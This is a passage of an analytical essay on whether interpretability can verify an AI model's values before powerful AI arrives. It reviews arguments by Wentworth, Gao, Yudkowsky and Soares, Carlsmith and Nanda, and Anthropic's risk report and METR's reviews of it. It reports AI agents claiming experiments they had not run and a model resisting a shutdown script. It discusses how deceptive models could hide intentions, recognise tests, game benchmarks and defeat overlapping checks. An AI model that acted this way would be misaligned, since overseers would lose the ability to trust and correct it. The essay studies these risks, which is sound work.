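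*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) gives a clearer example from physics. Each collision between gas molecules in a box magnifies any uncertainty about their motion. Soon the only facts that help predict the gas's behaviour are its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A superintelligence with slightly imperfect measurements would have to summarise the gas the same way a human physicist does, even if its mind worked very differently.

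If human values are natural in this sense, a network trained to predict a world full of humans will already represent them. Developers could then train it further on feedback about what people want. That feedback is always flawed, and a model might learn the flaws. But Wentworth thought a model might use its existing concept of human values instead, if the feedback were good enough to point to that concept but too noisy to reveal how people had collected it. He gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would contain a simple representation of human values and, if they did, a 10–20% chance that further training would lead the model to use it. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, which he rounded to about 10%. He put the long-run chance at perhaps half that, since the first aligned AI would have to help align its successors while nobody could be sure it was aligned itself.

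Wentworth's 10% is an estimate of the chance that value learning succeeds by luck. He expected the main failure to be deception, including the unintended kind in which people keep whichever models look right, and his scenario had no built-in way to detect it. He thought the limiting factor was finding the representation of human values inside the model, so better interpretability would improve the odds, though he didn't say by how much.

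Wentworth later raised the estimate from 70% to at least 85%, but he also said it was for a narrower claim than most readers had assumed. He is confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less sure about human values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. This clarification weakens the case for finding values inside a model more than the higher estimate strengthens it, because a model could have excellent concepts of people, liberty and pain without any one representation of how people weigh them against each other.

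*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) turns the idea into a procedure, which Wentworth named "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the model has an internal concept of some suitable target, and that it makes plans with a general-purpose search process that can pursue any goal. Developers would then take three steps:

1. Find the model's concept of the target.
2. Find the search process.
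3. Rewire the search process so that it pursues the target.

This procedure is attractive because developers don't have to work out the model's original goal, which the new one replaces. But they would still face a version of the fourth question, because they would need to know that the search process was the only part of the model that determined its goals.

A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubts this, using the chess program Stockfish as an example. Stockfish searches through possible moves, but it is fast because it also uses specialised rules of thumb to judge which positions are likely to win. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the rules of thumb would be useless. A trained model might likewise have its original goal built into thousands of shortcuts. Another commenter asks whether anyone could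 retarget an adult human in this way, and Wentworth replies that people switch goals all the time. One colleague's tasks had ranged from resolving neighbours' complaints about a party to finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. This is good evidence that humans have general-purpose planning, but weaker evidence that someone could separate it from the rest of a trained network.

Partial success would also be more dangerous here than in Olah's scheme. An auditor who misunderstands a concept may miss a fault, but a developer who retargets a model at a misunderstood concept makes the mistake the model's goal. The third question, whether the content is what the developer intended, therefore has to be answered before anyone retargets the model. Wentworth did not think the procedure was robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He guessed that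 "what the user intends" would be easier to express in a model's concepts than "human values", but somebody would still have to choose the target well.

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth argues that the whole approach needs a better theory first. Researchers have treated neurons, or directions in the activations, as the units that carry concepts because these are easy to measure. He thinks they should work out what the natural units are instead of guessing. (Cammarata's finding about neurons suggests that one of the easy guesses may be nearly right.) According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the plan had hardly changed by the end of 2025, and Wentworth was still looking for a way to advance the theory. He makes a case that verification is possible in principle, but gives no particular reason to expect it soon.

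### Understanding the whole network

In late 2025 Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the aim of fully understanding neural networks when others were giving it up. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more immediate uses, and Anthropic's team has since made a similar shift, as Lindsey explains.

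Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares fully understanding a model to using a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. Programmers can also print a few values at a time and try to guess what is wrong, but a debugger often exposes wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao thinks a full understanding of a model would do the same for researchers trying to tell whether it is scheming. He also expects such knowledge to last longer, because someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when a new kind of model will break it.

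Gao's evidence is that explanations have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. At 64 channels per head, the circuit had more than 1,500 channels, and the explanation left out another major part of the network. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison makes the newer work look somewhat better than it is, because they trained new models to be easier to understand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also describes this approach. Gao guesses that the method will extend to existing models.

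A full explanation of a model would answer the fourth question, since it would leave no room for an unknown motive. Researchers can test how close they are by replacing a model's activations with the ones their explanations predict and checking whether it still performs as well. On the strictest tests of this general kind that Gao and his colleagues can devise, every existing method scores zero. Gao reasonably takes this as a sign that the field has a clear way to improve, but it also shows how far there is to go. He hopes to reach a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. He admits that full understanding may be impossible but argues that the potential benefit is large enough to justify the attempt. That is a good reason to fund the research, but a weaker reason to expect it to succeed in time.

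One commenter on Gao's post thinks the goal is impossible even in principle. They argue that to answer a single question about a model with certainty, a person must show that nothing else in the model invalidates the answer, and that a capable model contains too much detail for that. Another is more hopeful, and argues that ambitious interpretability, if it works in time, may be harder for a model to fool than more modest methods. They think existing research programmes could produce useful results with 10 years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour.

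### Letting AI do the research

The last suggestion is also the main answer to Amodei's worry that AI will advance faster than interpretability. If AI systems can do interpretability research, progress in AI also speeds up that research. Cammarata relies on this argument in a remark quoted in Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215*. He expects researchers to solve interpretability by the time it matters most, "as automated scientists keep improving".

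*Prospects for Alignment Automation* develops this argument in detail. It estimates that open-ended interpretability research requires an AI that can complete tasks that take a person 40 to 1,000 hours. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 100 to 250 days, such an AI should arrive between 2027 and 2030, with 66% confidence. Developers would train an AI to invent interpretability tools, then give each tool to a second AI along with a new set of problems about the model under study. One problem might be to predict which training examples would improve the model most. The first AI would receive a reward if its tool made the second AI's answers more accurate or reduced the computation needed to produce them.

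The forecast for what this would produce is mixed:

| Chance | Result of automated research |
|---|---|
| 5% | A complete translation of the network into concepts people understand |
| 35% | A general account of the network's parts that explains much of its performance |
| 25% | Many separate tools for particular tasks, with little general insight |
| 15% | Methods that use only behaviour turn out to work better |
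| 20% | Something else |

Only the first result would come close to solving the problem. With the second, *Prospects for Alignment Automation* expects the tools to help distinguish a model that deliberately underperforms from one that simply fails. It is much less confident that they would reveal a scheme to reach a distant goal, because the training problems would be much shorter than the scheme. More generally, the method needs problems whose answers a computer can check reliably, and nobody has an answer key for whether a model has a hidden motive. Automation should therefore help most with the first two questions and least with the fourth.

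Parts of automated interpretability already work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that searches for features, proposes competing explanations of what each one means and tests them with carefully chosen prompts. But *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how the bottleneck moved in 2025 from running experiments to checking the results. AI agents sometimes reported removing part of a network to test its role when their code showed they hadn't. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth similarly expects human understanding to remain the limit, since people have to tell real progress from plausible rubbish.

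Automating interpretability research could still make it possible to check values in time, even if powerful AI comes first. On Amodei's dates, interpretability would arrive three to nine years after powerful AI. If powerful AI made the remaining research ten times faster, that work would take roughly four to eleven months. A one-year lead, too short without this speedup, would then be enough if developers used it to wait. But they would be relying on an AI with unverified values to build the tools for checking those values. It would be safer to automate the research earlier, using models weak enough for ordinary tests and restrictions to contain, which is the hope described in *Prospects for Alignment Automation*.

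## The case that values will stay unverifiable and success is therefore unlikely

Yudkowsky expects that AI will become able to kill everyone before researchers can check its values, and that value learning will then almost certainly fail. He gave his reasons in *AGI ruin*, a list he posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. He and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, made the case to general readers in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

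According to *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a New York Times profile of 12 September 2025, Yudkowsky told the reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of the 2022 list, he says he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks current methods won't achieve even that. In its review of the book, Lawfare notes that his pessimism has stayed much the same since 2022, and judges the central thesis unproven.

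Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is impossible. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, he thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. His claim is that nobody will work out what is in the textbook in time. Five premises make up most of the argument:

1. Training rewards a model for its behaviour, which doesn't settle what its values are.
2. Most of the values that fit a model's training would be disastrous in a much more capable system.
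3. A capable model with bad values can behave well on purpose, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which values it has.
4. Researchers won't be able to read a model's values from its internal workings before the stakes are high.
5. The first time a model has a real chance to take over, failure kills everyone, so nobody can learn from it and try again.

### Why training might produce bad values

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution, which he considers the only known case of an optimising process producing general intelligence. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people didn't come to value having descendants for its own sake, and once they were clever enough they invented contraception.

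He also gives a reason to expect the same of AI. Training corrects a model's false beliefs about the world because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that produces high scores on every training task and the wrong behavior elsewhere. CoinRun's agent had this kind of goal. A model's skills should therefore carry over to new situations more reliably than the values its developers wanted. Feedback from people makes this worse, because a model may also learn their systematic errors.

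Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, objects in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that developers have far more control than this suggests. He argues that hundreds of millions of people could hardly be using AI models if developers couldn't shape them. He adds that nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows either, with its tens of millions of lines of code, yet people use and change it. This is good evidence that developers can shape behaviour in situations they can test, but Yudkowsky's argument already allows for that. Barak's reply doesn't settle what a model would do with an opportunity it has never had before.

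The second premise is easier to challenge. Evolution is a single case. The large number of possible bad values also doesn't show that bad values are likely, because training doesn't pick at random from all the values that fit the training data. Some researchers think it favours good ones. An AI also wouldn't have to share human values in full to meet Yudkowsky's own standard for success, which is only that it leaves people alive.

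A commenter on Barak's post argues that a model with values very close to humanity's might still be fatal. If the model is weak, it will mostly do helpful things, because cooperating with people is the best way for it to satisfy its values. A model that could take over might have values just as close and still get rid of people, because it could satisfy those values better without them. If so, optimists and pessimists would both expect years of helpful behaviour from weaker models, and seeing it wouldn't favour either view.

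### Why nobody would find out in time

The usual way to make a technology safe is to test it and, if it fails, try another method. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls one obstacle to this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his doping for years. An AI that passes a safety test may be safe, or it may be good at hiding what it does. Looking inside the model is the obvious answer, and Yudkowsky and Soares support trying this. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book, they recall that a decade earlier they urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to.

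But they guess that the field is only between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be. They compare it with what engineers understood about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Those engineers could have said what every number in the program meant and predicted the effect of changing any of them. Knowing which topics a number in a language model tends to go with tells researchers much less. Yudkowsky also expects a capable AI to think in concepts that would make little sense to people even if they could see them.

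The guessed gap ranges from 50-fold to 5,000-fold. If the field's progress doubled every year, a rate invented for illustration, it would close the smaller gap in under six years and the larger in just over twelve. The shorter time is compatible with Amodei's bet on 5 to 10 years. The guess also predates Cammarata's finding that most neurons have one main function.

AIs that do research might speed up interpretability work, and Nanda says in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that he can't predict what huge numbers of them would achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI weak enough to trust won't understand a stronger one much better than human experts do, and that an AI clever enough to understand it would itself be dangerous. Barak thinks they overlook everything between these two cases. Human experts with AI assistants are already more capable than human experts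 alone, and they become more capable as the models improve. Whether they improve faster than the models become hard to interpret is an empirical question.

### The test that nobody can repeat

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who wants to know whether their colleague Bob would make a safe dictator. That person could first make Bob the mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still overpower him, so his good conduct would be little evidence of what he'd do with an army.

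The same difficulty affects interpretability. Researchers who could read an AI's thoughts might try to predict what it would think if it really could take over. Their prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, which they could only have tested on weaker minds. If researchers measure the detection rate in the earlier formula on today's models, it might not apply to a model that could take over.

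Barak replies that there will be many Bobs, with AI systems doing the work of an intern, then of a manager, and perhaps running a town and a province before anyone gives one a country. For the disaster to come as a surprise, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He thinks this is very unlikely, and expects failures of growing size long before one that could kill everyone.

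The order in which AIs gain abilities matters a great deal here. One commenter supposes that AIs above some capability level *X* can reliably hide their intentions, and that AIs can take over only at a much higher level, *Y*. Researchers could then study deceptive models only below *X*, but would need methods that work up to *Y*. If AIs became able to attempt a takeover before they could hide reliably, there would be failures to learn from, as Barak expects. In his list, Yudkowsky makes a rough guess that deception is about the median problem in order of appearance, which would mean that half of the problems with superintelligence first appear after models have started to deceive people.

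Gradual progress can also end in a sudden change of behaviour. Another commenter imagines an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act when it believes the chance is 23%. It looks safe for 22 days. If developers could trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it would act on day 18. They would probably stop it and learn something valuable, but they would have to accept an 18% chance that the takeover would succeed.

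Even clear warning signs may not help. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible. OceanGate fitted the hull with sensors and told critics that it would detect problems in advance. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull's strain. The company kept diving, and in June 2023 the submersible imploded and killed everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that measurements are of little use without a theory of which readings are dangerous.

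The case also supports a different lesson, since some people at OceanGate evidently knew enough to stop but weren't in charge. The company's director of marine operations warned in January 2018 that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring wasn't enough, and the company fired him. Barak accepts that AI developers might likewise explain away a series of growing failures. A commenter who worked with him on a study of deceptive models adds that the observed rate of misbehaviour could fall to zero without anyone having fixed the cause, as models get better at recognising tests and developers train against the misbehaviour they see. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy first attempt, so any disaster that served as a warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI.

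### Carlsmith's less extreme conclusion

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith begins with a similar problem. If people are relying on an AI's motives to prevent a takeover, they must think it will have some real chance of taking over. Nobody can safely give it that chance to see whether it refuses, so its good behaviour has to carry over from the situations developers can test to one they can't. Carlsmith points out that this problem comes from the stakes and has little to do with the AI being artificial. People have rarely tested what other people do when offered absolute power, and the record of dictators is discouraging.

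Yudkowsky thinks good behaviour will fail to carry over, while Carlsmith thinks nobody knows yet and that it may carry over quite well, which is the main reason his odds are less extreme. Without a direct test, people can't confirm that an AI is safe, but the lack of a test isn't evidence that the AI is dangerous. Someone who can't run the test still has their earlier estimate of the odds that the AI is safe, which is near zero only if they already accept that most values that fit the training are bad.

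Carlsmith also sees several ways to improve on the initial estimate. Developers could offer an AI fake opportunities to take over and safely measure how well it tells them from real ones, because that is an ordinary skill. The test could still miss an AI that can't tell them apart but misbehaves at random 0.1% of the time. If that AI faced one fake opportunity and then a million real ones, developers would have a one in a thousand chance of catching it beforehand, and it would make about a thousand real attempts.

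Thousands of experiments on how training shapes motives might eventually justify trusting a model without directly testing its motives, which is roughly how people come to trust each other. Interpretability could help even if it never found a model's motives, because a model that is planning to deceive people has to reason about the consequences, and researchers might be able to read that reasoning. Carlsmith considers it risky to count on great progress in interpretability without a lot of help from AI. But his estimate of the odds of success would approach zero only if all of these approaches failed, and he doesn't think anyone knows enough to be confident that they will.

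### Finding bad values and building good ones

In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a developer would do next if interpretability worked and the developer could see that its model was planning to kill people. A developer can detect bad values without knowing how to produce good ones. Carlsmith makes the same distinction between "read access" to an AI's motives and "write access", and notes that people can often read things they can't rewrite.

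The developer could train the model until the alarm stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this mostly to teach it to hide its thoughts, though Cundy and Gleave's experiment suggests that this isn't inevitable. Their deeper objection is that there may be no separate "deceptive part" to remove. If a model's goals differ from its developers', deceiving them would advance those goals. It would detect this through the same general ability it uses to find useful opportunities in any other task, which developers want to keep.

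Repairs do sometimes work. Yudkowsky describes a demonstration, given by December 2024, in which the research lab Transluce examined a small language model that said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Activations linked to dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September were unusually strong, and in those contexts 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the work because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought so directly. But the model could already compare decimals, so the researchers only had to remove a distraction, whereas a model with bad values may have no good ones underneath.

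Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent formula for a corrigible AI, which would let people correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility is an easier target than good values, and it would give developers the second try that the argument says they lack. But almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, so Yudkowsky compares making an AI corrigible to training a system that is good at arithmetic to believe, as a special exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn to say so in training, but the exception would probably fail on new problems.

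The remaining option is to discard the model and train another. This works only if some run eventually yields good values and nobody else uses a bad model in the meantime. In MIRI's edition of the list, Yudkowsky expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first group gaining that ability. On this view, interpretability is necessary but far from sufficient. It might still prevent a catastrophe if its findings persuaded everyone to stop, which is what he and Soares recommend. Stopping would give people more time to work on value learning, though it would not itself count as success.

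### What a working check would do to the estimate

If people can't check a model's values and can't try again, the chance of success is the prior probability that training produces good values. The claims about behaviour, interpretability and retries rule out ways of improving on that prior, but they don't lower it. The estimate is low because of the claim that most values that fit the training are bad. Someone who accepted the other premises but had a prior of 50% would still expect success half the time.

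Yudkowsky attributes practically all of the danger to the lack of retries. Engineers often face poor odds on a first attempt and succeed by making many more. A reliable check on a model's values would allow some retries, because a developer could discover a failure by looking inside the model before it killed anyone. Dropping the premise that values will stay unverifiable therefore also weakens the premise that there are no retries, provided the check still works on the most capable models.

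The table shows how much this could help if the check is perfect, the training runs are independent, and no competitor uses a bad model first.

| Prior for each run | Success with 1 run | Success with 10 runs | Success with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

If the hypothetical pessimist with a 0.1% prior became certain that interpretability would work, their estimate of the chance of success would rise from 1.1% to 20%. Reaching 20% by retraining alone would take about 223 runs, which would cost over $2 trillion at $10 billion each. If inspecting the failures taught developers enough to raise the prior to 2%, it would take only 11 runs. A check is therefore valuable to a pessimist mostly if it helps people learn how to give AI good values, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

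A similar calculation works for Yudkowsky's 99.5%, although he gave that figure in conversation and may not have meant it precisely. It leaves at most a 0.5% chance of success, so the chance that interpretability works times the chance of success if it does can't exceed 0.5%. Someone who shared his estimate and gave interpretability a 5% chance of working would have to put success at no more than 10% even if it worked. If they gave it a 1% chance, the limit would be 50%, so learning that it had worked could raise their estimate of success from 0.5% to as much as 50%.

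## The case that interpretability will be one unreliable check among several

In a May 2025 post, Nanda argued against his earlier view that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. Like Yudkowsky, he doubts that current interpretability research will let anyone verify that a superintelligence is safe. But he has the same doubt about every other method, so he concludes that developers should combine several imperfect checks, including interpretability.

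By "high reliability" he tentatively meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. If verification has to meet that standard, his view implies a low P(*I*) in the formula for the overall chance of success. Interpretability could still raise another term in the formula, the chance of success without verification, by catching some bad models that other tests miss.

### Why looking inside has its own errors

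Nanda no longer makes the familiar argument that a deceptive AI can fake its answers more easily than its internal processing. He still accepts the argument's criticism of behavioural tests, but he objects that its proponents demand near-certainty from those tests and not from interpretability, which has serious problems even if no model ever tries to hide anything.

Interpretability tools are approximate. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations imperfectly, and anything lost in the rebuilding is missing from its list of features. Researchers also have no known correct account of what a model is computing to check their findings against, so they can't easily measure how much they have missed. Most of the best results come from small or outdated models, and extending those results to the largest models would probably take a lot of AI labour, which could introduce further mistakes.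 A clever enough model might also learn to arrange its computations so that a particular tool couldn't read them.

Even a striking result can have more than one explanation. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda described an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome, so the edit appeared to have replaced the old fact. Later work suggested that the edit had only overridden it. If a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would answer Rome. A developer could similarly believe they had removed a bad motive when they had only suppressed it, and Nanda notes that breaking a suppression is much easier than recreating something that is gone.

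Nanda isn't very confident in his forecast, mainly because he can't predict what huge numbers of automated researchers would achieve. He thinks it reasonably likely that they will do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research before superintelligence arrives. They might find an unexpected breakthrough, or inspect every feature in a model in detail. His pessimism is therefore mostly about what human researchers can achieve, and someone who expects automated research to arrive early could accept nearly all of it and still set P(*I*) fairly high.

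### Proving that nothing is there

Nanda also expects interpretability to be better at showing that a model is misaligned (has values that conflict with its developers' intentions) than at showing that it isn't. As Wiblin put it to him, researchers could understand 90% or even 99% of a model, and the deception could be in the rest.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a bad goal, and researchers search 90% of the model perfectly and find nothing. If the goal was equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that the model has no bad goal rises from 50% to 91%. Searching 99.9% of the model would raise it to 99.9%. But bad goals may be more likely to be in the part researchers can't explain. If half of all bad goals were in the last 0.1%, a perfect search of everything else would raise the chance only to 67%. Nanda thinks models have some clean structure and a long tail of messy special-case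 rules. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure.

Tests on models with known bad goals can help, but establishing high reliability takes a great many of them. A check that catches 30 out of 30 such models could still have a true detection rate of only about 90%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is at least 99.9% would take about 3,000 catches without a miss, even if the test models were realistic.

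One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. The reduced model might be capable enough to do safety research, or to supervise efforts to explain the last 0.1%. Another commenter agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny piece of a model it was meant to explain.

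Nanda doubted that the proposal would work with the current meaning of "understand". A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction keeps the exact value of each feature as well as its label, and those values could carry information that isn't in the label. Researchers who thought they were running only the understood part might be running the deception too. He conceded that a stricter definition could fix this, but he still worried about what might emerge from many parts that each made sense alone. He mainly doubted that anyone could reach 99.9%.

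Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott give a more general reason for that doubt in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that complex systems are usually hard to explain from the bottom up, and that it may be impossible to compress a huge network into an account a person can understand. A meteorologist, for example, studies fronts and pressure systems without following individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to something researchers care about, such as honesty.

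One possible reply is a comparison with biology. Nanda told Wiblin that biologists have learned an enormous amount about how living things work, even though living things are also too complicated for elegant laws. Neural networks are also much easier to experiment on, because researchers can rerun one with a single part changed and everything else the same, which nobody can do with a storm or a human brain. To find where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, for example, researchers can ask it which sport Jordan played and then which sport Babe Ruth played. They then rerun the Ruth question, replacing the activations in one piece of the network with those from the Jordan question. If the answer changes to basketball, that piece carries the fact.

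The reply shows that researchers can learn a lot from the bottom up, but it doesn't show that they can learn everything. Top-down methods can't prove that something is absent either, because they have the same blind spot as a probe. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, researchers may be able to answer the first three questions about a model's values without a full explanation, but probably not the fourth, which is whether anything else drives its choices.

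### What several weak checks add up to

Checks can be much stronger together than separately. Suppose again that 10% of training runs yield acceptable values, and that a check never flags an acceptable model but misses 20% of bad ones, so passing multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by 5. Of 1,000 models, all 100 acceptable ones pass, and so do 180 of the 900 bad ones, so a model that passes is 36% likely to be acceptable.

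A second check that is equally good and makes its mistakes independently of the first would miss 20% of the remaining 180 bad models, leaving 36. Together, the two checks would multiply the odds by 25, so a model that passed both would be 74% likely to be acceptable. Five such checks would raise that to more than 99%.

This calculation fails if some bad models can pass both checks for the same reason. In the table, each check alone still misses 20% of bad models, and only the share that both miss changes.

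| Share of bad models that can always fool both checks | Bad models that pass both, out of 900 | Combined strength | Chance of acceptable values after passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 25 | 74% |
| 5% | 66 | 13.6 | 60% |
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 50% |
| 20% | 180 | 5 | 36% |

In the last row, the second check adds nothing. The overlap also limits further checks. If 10% of the 900 bad models can fool every check, those 90 will pass however many checks a developer uses, and the chance that a passing model is acceptable can't exceed 53%.

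A poor second check that fails for different reasons from the first can therefore be more useful than a good one that shares the first check's weakness. A second check that missed half of all bad models, independently of the first, would raise the chance to 53%, slightly more than the better check in the 10% row. This supports Nanda's claim that interpretability is worth having even if it is no more accurate than behavioural tests.

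How confident a developer can become by combining mediocre checks depends on the prior. With independent checks of strength 5, someone who thinks 90% of training runs yield acceptable values needs only two to be 99% confident in a model that passes. Someone with a prior of 0.1% needs eight, and it is hard to think of eight ways to examine a model that share no weakness. The case for combining checks should therefore appeal mostly to people who already expect training to go fairly well.

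### Whether the checks would fail together

The main reason to expect internal and behavioural checks to make different mistakes is that they measure different things. A commenter on Nanda's post points out that companies put heavy pressure on what their models say, so a model may learn to sound friendly whatever its values are. Its activations are under less of this pressure, so they may be a more reliable guide to those values. The two methods' ordinary errors also seem unrelated, since whether a researcher mislabels a feature doesn't depend on whether the model can tell it is being tested.

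Researchers can also use one method to improve the other. Nanda suggests steering a model so that it no longer believes it is in a test, and then watching what it does. Probes that need little compute could monitor a model all the time and trigger a slower, more accurate check whenever they detected something suspicious.

Sometimes a simpler method, reading the model's written reasoning, is enough to explain its behaviour. Nanda's team investigated a model that interfered with a script that would shut it down while it was solving maths problems, even after someone had asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the reasoning the model wrote before acting, and found that it seemed to be treating the problems as something it had to finish first. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero,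 so they did not need to examine its activations.

But written reasoning isn't always an accurate record of how a model reached its answer. Nanda also told Wiblin about models that were asked whether magnesium or aluminium had the larger atomic number, and changed their answer depending on which metal came first. They gave a plausible argument each time and never mentioned the order.

All these checks could fail at once. Researchers record a model's activations during the same test in which they observe its behaviour, so if the model recognises the test and therefore never considers misbehaving, there may be no deceptive thought for a probe to find. Wiblin raised this worry about both interpretability and written reasoning. Probes also depend on behavioural evidence, because researchers usually build them from examples in which they already know whether the model was lying. A kind of deception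 that nobody has caught will be missing from both those examples and the behavioural tests.

Training could also make internal and behavioural checks fail together. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Repeatedly choosing training methods whose models pass both kinds of check could weaken both in the same way.

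The overlap between the checks' failures probably grows as models become more capable. A weak model with bad values mostly escapes detection through a gap in one tool, and another tool may not have that gap. A model that understands how its developers examine it could use that knowledge to evade many checks. Nanda is therefore much more optimistic about combining checks on the powerful systems that come before superintelligence than on superintelligence itself.

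### What a current judgement of low risk rests on

AI companies already combine several kinds of weak evidence to judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models received, and an assessment of the models themselves. Each ground alone supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but the overall rating is "very unlikely".

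It is reasonable to infer the stronger claim from the weaker ones if the four grounds are fairly independent. But one limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If earlier models also recognised tests, their apparently good record would be unreliable for the same reason as the current assessment, and two of the four grounds would weaken together.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI risks. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate to confidently rule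 out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. A deeper investigation might have found better or worse evidence about the models' values. The agreement that risk was low is hardly evidence that value learning had succeeded, because a model with bad values would also have been low-risk if it couldn't do much harm.

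Having independent checks matters more as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden bad values, and a 1% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it did. The risk is 0.1%. If a later model has the same 10% chance of bad values but a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 5%. To bring the risk back to 0.1%, developers would have to cut the chance of bad values to 0.2%, which takes enough evidence to multiply the odds that the model's values are good by about 55. Three additional independent checks would be enough if each multiplied the odds by 5. But if one in ten models with bad values could pass every additional check, no number of checks would be enough, because together they could multiply the odds by at most 10.

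The limits on capability are also shrinking quickly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

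Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views instead of trusting the evaluators' judgement. To judge a set of imperfect checks, those scientists would need to see which bad models each check missed, because detection rates alone don't show whether the checks missed the same ones.

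## The case that success does not depend on reading values

Some researchers think that training usually gives a model acceptable values and that ordinary testing will catch most of the exceptions. If they are right, success doesn't depend on learning to read values from a model's internal workings. Someone who expects 90% of training runs to yield acceptable values, for example, needs only a couple of decent checks.

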